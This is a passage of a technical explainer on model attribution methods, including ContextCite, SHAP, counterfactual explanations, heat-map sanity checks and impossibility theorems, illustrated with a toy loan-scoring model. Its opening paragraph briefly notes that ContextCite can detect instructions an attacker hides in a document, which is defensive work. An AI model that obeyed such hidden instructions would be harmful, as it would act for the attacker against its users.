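ContextCite looks for the passages that caused a model to make a statement, whereas the citations that chatbots add to their answers usually point to passages that support it. Suppose a model summarises a loan applicant's file and misreads "no missed payments since 2019" as a record of missed payments. No passage supports the summary, but ContextCite should mark the misread sentence, and a loan officer could then correct the mistake. ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. In tests with two kinds of attack, it gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

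ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, but not the model's weights. A customer who sees only the finished answer doesn't have that probability, so the company that runs the model would have to supply it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) replaces LIME's adjustable weights with a fixed rule for dividing joint effects. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

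φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if someone adds all the features in random order.

Applicant A's two features can come in two orders.

| Order | Stable income adds | Low debt adds |
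|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 | 30 |
| Debt first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

The Shapley values are 40 and 20, which add up to 60, the difference between A's score and C's. Each feature gets half of the interaction. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same values here.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores plus the output for no features add up to the model's output; a missing feature scores 0; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the proof does not determine what v(S) should be. A bank's model needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to choose values for the absent ones.

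The formula takes a lot of computation because n features form 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software can draw random orders of the features and average what each one adds. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the typical error.

Lundberg and Lee also found a way to get Shapley values from a linear fit like LIME's, which they call Kernel SHAP. A copy with s of the n features present gets the weight

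(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. With ten features, the weight is 0.1 for a copy with one feature or nine, and about 0.0014 for a copy with five. Nearly empty copies therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete. If the fit uses every set and must match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are, it gives the Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample of the sets, and it needs fewer runs of the model than random orders do for similar accuracy.

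Occlusion, LIME and SHAP disagree about applicant A only because of the interaction term, 20IJ. Without it, all three would give 30 and 10. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for smooth models. Any method that satisfies completeness and a few other common conditions gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Their bound on the size of the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear, and is zero for a linear model.

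### One refusal, two reasons

Shapley values depend on the baseline, just as integrated gradients do. Applicant B has a stable income but high debt, and the bank refuses her with a score of 50. If the baseline is an applicant with neither a stable income nor low debt, such as C, the Shapley values are +30 for income and 0 for debt, because B and C have the same debt. If the baseline is an approved applicant, such as A, the values are 0 for income and −30 for debt.

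The bank could therefore write to B that her income helped her and her debt made no difference, or that her debt lowered her score by 30 points. The two statements differ only in which applicant the bank compares her with, and the model does not determine that choice. Even without the interaction, the two baselines would give different reasons, either +30 for income and 0 for debt, or 0 for income and −10 for debt.

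The comparison with A is more useful to B, because she wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved others. But a bank that relies on default settings may compare her with C instead. According to Sarpong and Commey, many implementations of gradient-based methods use a baseline of all zeros, which here is applicant C.

### Features that go together

SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average of many past applicants instead of with one person. To remove a feature, the software fills in values from past applicants and averages the resulting scores. In independent sampling, which researchers often call interventional, it takes these values from all past applicants, whatever the applicant's other features are. In conditional sampling, often called observational, it takes them only from past applicants who share the applicant's remaining features.

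Suppose 40% of past applicants had both a stable income and low debt, 40% had neither, 10% had only the income and 10% had only the low debt. Their average score is 48. If the software removes B's debt, independent sampling gives an average of 65, because half of all past applicants had low debt. Conditional sampling gives 74, because 80% of those with a stable income had low debt. If the software removes B's income instead, the average is 35 with independent sampling and 26 with conditional sampling. The Shapley formula therefore gives two more explanations of her score, one for each sampling method.

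| B compared with | Stable income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither advantage (C) | +30 | 0 |
| An approved applicant (A) | 0 | −30 |
| The average, independent sampling | +16 | −14 |
| The average, conditional sampling | +25 | −23 |

With conditional sampling, a feature can get credit even when the model doesn't use it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum give an example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. If both are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. Independent sampling gives the whole 1/2 to the first feature. Conditional sampling gives each feature 1/4, because anyone who knows the second feature also knows the first.

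Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent sampling is the correct way to explain a model, and that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional sampling. Lundberg and Lee had used independent sampling only as an approximation that was easier to compute.

Independent sampling can create applicants who could not exist. If a bank's records include age and years of employment, a sampled applicant may be 20 years old with 30 years of work. The network's training data included no such person, so its output may be arbitrary, and that output becomes part of the explanation of a real applicant's result. Conditional sampling avoids most of these cases, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a difficulty of the approach.

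Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features twice, once by each kind of Shapley value. They then followed each ranking in order, replacing up to ten features with their averages across all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent sampling.

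This result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear until its last step, which turned the total into a probability. In a linear model, the independent Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, and replacing the feature with the average removes exactly that amount. But the conclusion still holds for a refused applicant, because improving a feature the model doesn't use will not get her a loan.

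Chen and colleagues' other main example favours conditional sampling. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Their model tended to rely on only one gene from a group that varied together. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group, and so identified more of the 40 genes. That would suit a biologist deciding which genes to study next, who would care about the disease rather than the model.

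An auditor may want both versions. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, and conditional sampling still gave the index some credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could likewise use conditional sampling to look for signs that a loan model that isn't given ethnicity relies on stand-ins for it. But if a lender used the same calculation to explain a decision to an applicant, its letter could cite a fact the model never received. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy.

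### Counterfactual explanations

B may care less about how her 50 points break down than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, the bank searches for the altered application x* that is closest to the original x and still reaches the cut-off:

minimise distance(x, x*) subject to f(x*) ≥ 60

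B has only two features to change. Without a stable income, she would score 20. Her counterfactual explanation is that with low debt, she would have scored 80 and the bank would have approved her. This explanation involves no baseline, and the bank can verify it with a single query, which makes it attractive where the law requires a bank to give reasons.

The attributions are less helpful to her. The comparison with C would lead her to conclude, wrongly, that her debt does not matter. The comparison with A would show her that her debt is the problem, but she would also need to know the cut-off to tell whether reducing it would be enough. If she read the −14 from independent sampling as the number of points she could recover, she would expect a score of 64 with low debt, but she would get 80.

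Reading an attribution this way would harm applicant C. Compared with A, his Shapley values are −40 for income and −20 for debt. He might work for a year to get a stable income, expecting 40 more points and a score of exactly 60. He would score 50, and the bank would refuse him again. His counterfactual explanation is that he needs both a stable income and low debt. The Shapley values divide the 20-point interaction between the two features, but C would gain those points only by changing both.

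A counterfactual explanation also depends on choices. Someone has to define the distance between two applications, for example by deciding how many pounds of debt equal one year in a job, and rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Several changes may be equally small. Applicant A would have lost her approval if she had lacked either a stable income or low debt, so her approval has two counterfactual explanations, and neither shows that her income counted for more than her low debt. A real application with 20 features may have many such explanations, and the bank decides which to send.

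Another weakness of counterfactual methods is that they assume a person can change one fact without affecting the rest. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes this criticism and proposes Shapley values that account for how one feature affects another. Suppose B pays off her debt by selling the van she uses for work. If she loses her stable income as a result, she will score 30 instead of 80, and following the explanation will have left her worse off even though it was correct about the model.

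### A comparison on data with known formulas

Nobody has a list of correct scores for checking attributions on a real loan model. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), by a researcher at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, therefore uses artificial data. Katakam made three tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the answer, through a known formula. Katakam then trained a neural network on each task and compared the rankings from five attribution methods with the ranking from the formula. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

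| Method | Linear formula | Non-linear formula | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, adjusts gradient times input using patterns in the gradients across the training data. LIME was almost as good on the linear formula but by far the worst on interactions, as expected of a method that fits a linear model.

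No method was best on every test. Katakam counted how many of the relevant features each method ranked at the top. LIME did best on the linear formula, and SHAP was ahead by a thousandth on the non-linear one. Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, on incomes and credit card defaults, by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. The five methods were very close. Integrated gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on incomes, and LIME came first on credit card defaults.

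AGOP-IxG's lead on the artificial data deserves some scepticism, partly because its inventor ran the test. In addition, for the two tasks that were not linear, Katakam defined the correct scores as gradient times input, computed from the true formula, which is close to what AGOP-IxG itself computes. For applicant A, this definition gives 50 and 30, whereas the Shapley values are 40 and 20. Both rank her two features in the same order, but with more features the order can differ, and SHAP would then score lower even if it had computed the Shapley values perfectly. The test also used a version of SHAP that needs access to the network's internals, so the results may not hold for Kernel SHAP. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that researchers have not agreed on what a correct explanation is, and others have proved limits on what attributions can establish about a model.

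## Testing whether heat maps reflect the model

Real photographs and X-rays don't come with correct scores for how much each part of the image influenced the model, so researchers have to check heat maps indirectly. The most persuasive evidence for heat maps comes from cases where a map pointed to a shortcut and an experiment then confirmed that the model used it.

### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed

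*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patterns across a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two models recognised horses about equally well. The network scored 81.60% and the older model scored 80.45%.

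Relevance propagation maps for the network highlighted the horse and its rider, while those for the older model were brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, but nobody had noticed when the collection became a benchmark.

When the researchers then removed the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. These results show, independently of the heat map, that the older model relied on the tag.

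The neural network also used a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the software filled the empty space around pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the maps by eye, but found it with a program that sorts large numbers of maps into groups. They then confirmed it by filling the space differently, which strongly affected the output.

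In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

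The COVID-19 detectors' heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the tokens labeling left and right, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the tokens between positive and negative images, the output changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The researchers also trained separate networks to make negative images look positive and the reverse. These networks often added or removed tokens and altered the image borders, and the detectors usually assigned the altered images to the other class.

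*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also includes heat maps that highlight tubes, heart-monitor wires and annotations, but describes these only as possible shortcuts. That caution is appropriate because a heat map alone can't establish that the model depends on the features highlighted. Published successes also don't show how often heat maps are wrong, because researchers have little reason to publish maps that led to no finding.

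### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a network should change if the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into two tests. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained network's last layer with random numbers and drew the map again. They continued layer by layer until nothing the network had learned was left. They ran this test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

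For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a 0 looks like, so its map for a 0 should differ from the map from a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation through each ReLU, failed both. In the first test, its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. In the second, they still covered most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backprop.

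Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. When they included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the image can remain visible even if the gradient is random. A person who sees only the size of the scores could mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

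The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explained how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLU units around it are switched on. The same units are on throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an edge and the gradient changes with it, even if the weights are random. The resulting map looks sensible because objects have edges. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that this fault may extend to any method that satisfies completeness and a few related conditions, because all such methods stay close to gradient times input.

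### Objections to the randomisation test

A heat map can also be correct if it stays the same when a random network replaces the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, and then the correct maps for the two networks are similar.

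They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both marked the relevant object for the trained networks. For a random network, both methods marked both halves of the paired photographs. The evidence is mostly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores what a network has learned.

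Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. One of Adebayo and colleagues' measures was structural similarity, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. It includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.05 and a C of 0.001, the factor is then about 0.01, which counts as an almost complete change. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass. The same doubt applies to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), where every method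 that left the gradient unmodified responded to random weights. That paper itself suggests that randomisation makes gradients noisier.

Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so an accurate map must give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. In their experiment with VGG-16, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after they randomised the upper layers. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so an accurate map of that network should change little.

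This argument doesn't fully excuse Guided Backprop, whose maps also survived the randomisation of every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's objection covers that case better.

In another test, Binder and colleagues replaced the regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and tracked the fall in the network's output. Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation, which had done worse on the randomisation test, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several members of the team helped to invent relevance propagation, so an independent repetition would be welcome. Their point about noise is mathematical and does not depend on this result. Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing it is serious only if a random network's map ought to look different from the trained network's.

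### Removing pixels and retraining

The network did not train on partly blurred pictures, so its output may fall because a blurred picture is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, deals with this by training a new network. The researchers compute a map for every image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value, train a network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. They then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing pixels at random.

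In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) summarise the outcome by saying that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking, and that how the methods ranked against each other varied from one dataset to another. Doing no better than random is a poor result, since a random ranking can be made without access to the network.

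But a correct map can do badly on ROAR if the image contains the same information in several places. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, for example, a map might correctly mark the metal token a network relied on, but a new network trained without the token could identify the hospital from another region and lose no accuracy.

The retrained network also differs from the one the map was meant to explain, and equally accurate networks can rely on different patterns. ROAR therefore mostly measures whether the marked pixels contain information about the label that the rest of the image lacks. This helps a developer decide which measurements to collect, but it is less useful to a patient who wants to know what led to her diagnosis. Katakam's tests on real data used a similar procedure and have the same limitation.

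### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Researchers can check whether a heat map marks the same area of an X-ray that radiologists outline as showing a disease. Saporta and colleagues did this in 2022 with seven heat map methods, including Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting report that all seven located the findings significantly less well than radiologists did. The size of the gap depended on the disease.

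*MedicalPatchNet* uses one such measure, the hit rate, on the ten conditions in CheXlocalize, Saporta and colleagues' collection of outlined X-rays. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the expert's outline. Overlap, a more demanding measure, is the area that both the map and the outline cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If a map marks 400 pixels, the outline contains 300, and they share 200, the overlap is 200/500, or 0.4. Grad-CAM can have a good hit rate but poor overlap because its large cells extend past the edges of a small lesion.

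Poor agreement is a good reason not to use these maps to locate disease. It is less clear whether the maps are unfaithful to the network, because either the map or the network may be at fault. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube, its map should mark the tube, which lies outside the radiologist's outline of the disease. A map that marked the lung instead would score better but misrepresent the network. The tests in which Simonyan and Selvaraju and their colleagues located objects in photographs have the same limitation.

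*MedicalPatchNet* avoids part of this problem with a network that scores each image patch separately and uses those scores as the map. Its average AUC was 0.907 on the ten conditions and 0.902 on a wider set of 14, compared with 0.908 and 0.911 for a conventional network. The design removes one possible source of error with only a small loss in AUC, which supports Rudin's view that designers should consider interpretable models first.

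### When methods disagree

Someone who can't tell which method is right may try several and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues studied how often methods disagree, and called such conflicts the disagreement problem. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary, 84% of the practitioners in that study had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients often contradicted one another on four real datasets. The practitioners had no standard way to resolve the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb.

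Some disagreement between methods is harmless, such as the different numbers that occlusion, LIME and SHAP gave for loan applicant A. Disagreement matters more when it changes what a person would do, and the conflicting reasons for applicant B's refusal could have that effect.

Rules of thumb for choosing a heat map can make matters worse. A developer who always picks the clearest map will tend to pick Guided Backprop, whose maps people find more attractive than plain gradients. If he instead picks the map that best matches his expectations, he will rarely discover that the model is relying on a shortcut.

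More tests have not resolved the disagreement so far. Elangovan and Ting cite LATEC, a benchmark that applied 20 quality measures to 17 methods, in 7,560 combinations. The measures conflicted, so the rankings of the methods were unreliable. With that many measures, a developer can probably find one that favours almost any method.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on these success stories. It tested whether a heat map marks a watermark because the network has learned to rely on it or only because it stands out. The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a pale, translucent logo with text to the upper part of some of them.

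They trained networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, so it was no help in telling them apart. In the third, no picture had it. For each setting, they trained networks on five random divisions of the data with five sets of initial weights, and they measured the AUC on test images from all three settings.

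| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut. A useful heat map should therefore distinguish them from the networks in the second row.

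Clark and colleagues made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) and deconvolution (an older relative of Guided Backprop). They divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark's position by the average score of all pixels. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it in all three settings.

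They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The table compares the two settings in which the networks saw watermarks during training. The last two rows are controls that do not use a network.

| Method | Watermark present or absent in the picture | Watermark a useful clue or not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
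| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Relevance propagation (ε rule) | 70% | 3% |
| Relevance propagation (αβ rule) | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| Pixel values of the picture | 51% | 0% |

With the third setting included, the watermark's presence still explained 45% to 67% for the five methods. The watermark's scores were highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

To find out what made the watermark stand out, Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, while the pictures looked the same to a person. New networks trained on the recoded pictures were about as accurate as the earlier ones. Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal in the two settings with watermarks in the training pictures.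 One would expect this from methods that multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from zero. With deconvolution and the αβ rule, the watermark still raised the scores, which suggests that these methods respond more to its sharp edges.

In a second study, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues altered the brightness of whole images. In one setting, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. The networks learned this shortcut too, and their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on pictures where brightness was no longer a clue. Four of the methods gave more importance to the lightness values in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution did better, responding to the changes in brightness only when they had been a clue in training.

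Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect striking features of the picture and are largely independent of the model. The claim that they are largely independent of the model seems too strong. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean pictures and 0.871 when half of the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark affected their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark may accurately show what the network responded to, even though the watermark contains no information about the animal.

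The networks trained with watermarks on half of each animal may similarly have learned to detect the watermark so as to subtract its brightness from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues call a feature that helps in this way a suppressor, and removing it could make the model worse. They argue against this explanation on the grounds that the maps hardly differed between settings, but similar maps could have different causes.

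Another limitation is that the experiment used absolute values, which discard signs. The watermark should count towards "dog" in the first setting and favour neither animal in the second. The signs might show this difference, just as they showed a difference when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. The experiment also used only simple convolutional networks and each method's default settings.

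These reservations matter less to someone using an ordinary heat map to look for shortcuts. The map looks nearly the same whether the network relies on the watermark or has learned to discount it, so a bright watermark is not evidence of a shortcut. The same problem could affect medical images, in which lesions and metal tokens both tend to stand out.

Given the experiment's result, relevance propagation might have marked the copyright tag on the horse pictures even if the older model had not relied on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits still show that the model did rely on it. Their map for the neural network, which did not rely on the tag, marked the horse instead. But the researchers used different propagation rules for the two models, which may account for some of the difference between the maps.

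### Stability depends on the method

Developers sometimes present stable heat maps as a sign that a network is trustworthy. Elangovan and Ting argued in July 2026 that this claim means little unless the developer names the method used to make the maps. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three reached an AUC of at least 0.995. For each network, they used two relatives of Grad-CAM to make maps before and after the last stage of training, then measured how much the marked areas overlapped. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

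With LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.777 for InceptionV3, 0.699 for DenseNet201 and 0.519 for ResNet50V2. With Grad-CAM++, it was 0.643, 0.690 and 0.383, in the same order, so DenseNet201 replaced InceptionV3 as the most stable. For COVID-19 X-rays, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A company selling InceptionV3 could therefore publish only the LayerCAM figures.

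Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is an overstatement because ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. The experiment covers only two closely related methods and does not show which is more faithful. Stability is also not obviously desirable here, because the last stage of training changed layers that had been fixed until then, and a faithful map should change if the network now uses different parts of the image. But they are right in their main point that the same network can appear stable or unstable depending on the method, so neither result is a property of the network alone.

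### Results by method

The table shows how individual methods did on four of the tests. A dash means the study did not report a result for that method. Grad-CAM is the only method in the table without a poor result, but it has an entry for just one test, and it was among the methods that did worse than radiologists at locating disease.

| Method | Responds to random weights (Adebayo and colleagues; Binder and colleagues for relevance propagation) | Marks the right object in designed tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Finds areas that matter when blurred (Binder and colleagues) | Distinguishes a shortcut from an uninformative watermark (Clark and colleagues) |
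|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | yes | less well | – |
| Gradient times input | only in the signs | – | less well | – |
| Integrated gradients | only in the signs | – | less well | barely |
| Grad-CAM | yes | – | – | – |
| Guided Backprop | no | yes | better | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no | – | – | – |
| Relevance propagation | weakly | – | better | barely |
| Gradient SHAP | – | – | – | barely |
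| Deconvolution | – | – | – | barely |

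## What a correctly computed attribution still cannot show

Suppose an attribution method passes every test and its software implements the formula exactly. A refused loan applicant receives a score of +0.4 for her income and 0 for her age. She might conclude that a higher income would have helped, that the model ignored her age, or that income is a good guide to who repays. If the scores look odd, she might conclude that the bank's decision was wrong. Each of these conclusions needs information that the attribution does not contain.

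### Predicting the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee better than a random guess at how a model responds when one feature changes. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

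The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class. For any behaviour near the input, the class must include models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition. The theorem further assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is usually true.

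Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature varies by up to δ around its present value. She sees only the attribution and uses some rule to decide. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with a rising output, that it answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with a falling output, that it answers "falling". For every possible rule,

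specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A correctly computed attribution may not show how changing an input would change the score. For example, two models score an applicant on income alone. Both give 0.2 at the baseline income of 0 and 0.6 at her income of 50,000. Between 40,000 and 60,000, the first model's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the second's falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to income to equal her score minus the baseline score, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both models. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a pay rise would raise or lower her score.

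The attribution can also take any other value while the model treats people like her the same way. If the score at an income of 0 were 0.6 instead of 0.2, her attribution would be 0, but a pay rise would still change her score just as much. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, because the functions for the other features can be zero everywhere, which leaves the score for income unchanged.

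Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules. Liu and colleagues inferred that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival, but a value close to zero does not generally imply this.

### How often the inference fails

The theorem describes the worst case, which may be rare. A bank's training data, for example, would rarely produce the second model, because people with higher incomes usually repay more often. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance.

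Bilodeau and colleagues considered curves such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for curves of this kind, but the figure depends heavily on the baseline. With a single baseline value of 0.8, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time.

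Their experiments are closer to practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attribution predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the non-image data, probably because they measure what happens near the input.

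On images, every method performed close to chance. The experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, but people read heat maps by region, so this result counts less against the methods than it seems to.

### What escapes the theorem

A linear model is too simple for the theorem to apply. Each of its attributions is a weight multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows the baseline can divide the attribution by that distance to recover the weight. The sign alone can still mislead. In the earlier example, the woman who earned 30,000 had an income attribution of −0.1 relative to the average applicant, although a higher income would have raised her score.

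The theorem also does not rule out using the gradient for questions about sufficiently small changes, because the gradient measures the effect of such changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject completeness as too restrictive and build attributions without it. The theorem does not cover these methods, but this does not guarantee that they predict the effect of a change.

Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. In the earlier example of the bank's formula, a separate score for income and debt together could account for the 20 points that an applicant gets only by having both advantages.

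The most dependable way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model. A bank needs one query to find out whether an extra 5,000 of income would have changed a decision. It needs more queries to find out whether any change of up to δ in a feature would affect the output. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, a response of size ε must extend over an interval of length at least ε/L, so a query at a random point in the range detects it with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ). With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.2, and 11 such queries detect the response with a probability of at least 91%.

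The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar check on ten pixels at once would take roughly 20,000 queries. The check is practical for a suspected watermark but not for a whole photograph, so somebody has to choose which pixels to test.

### Features that help without carrying information

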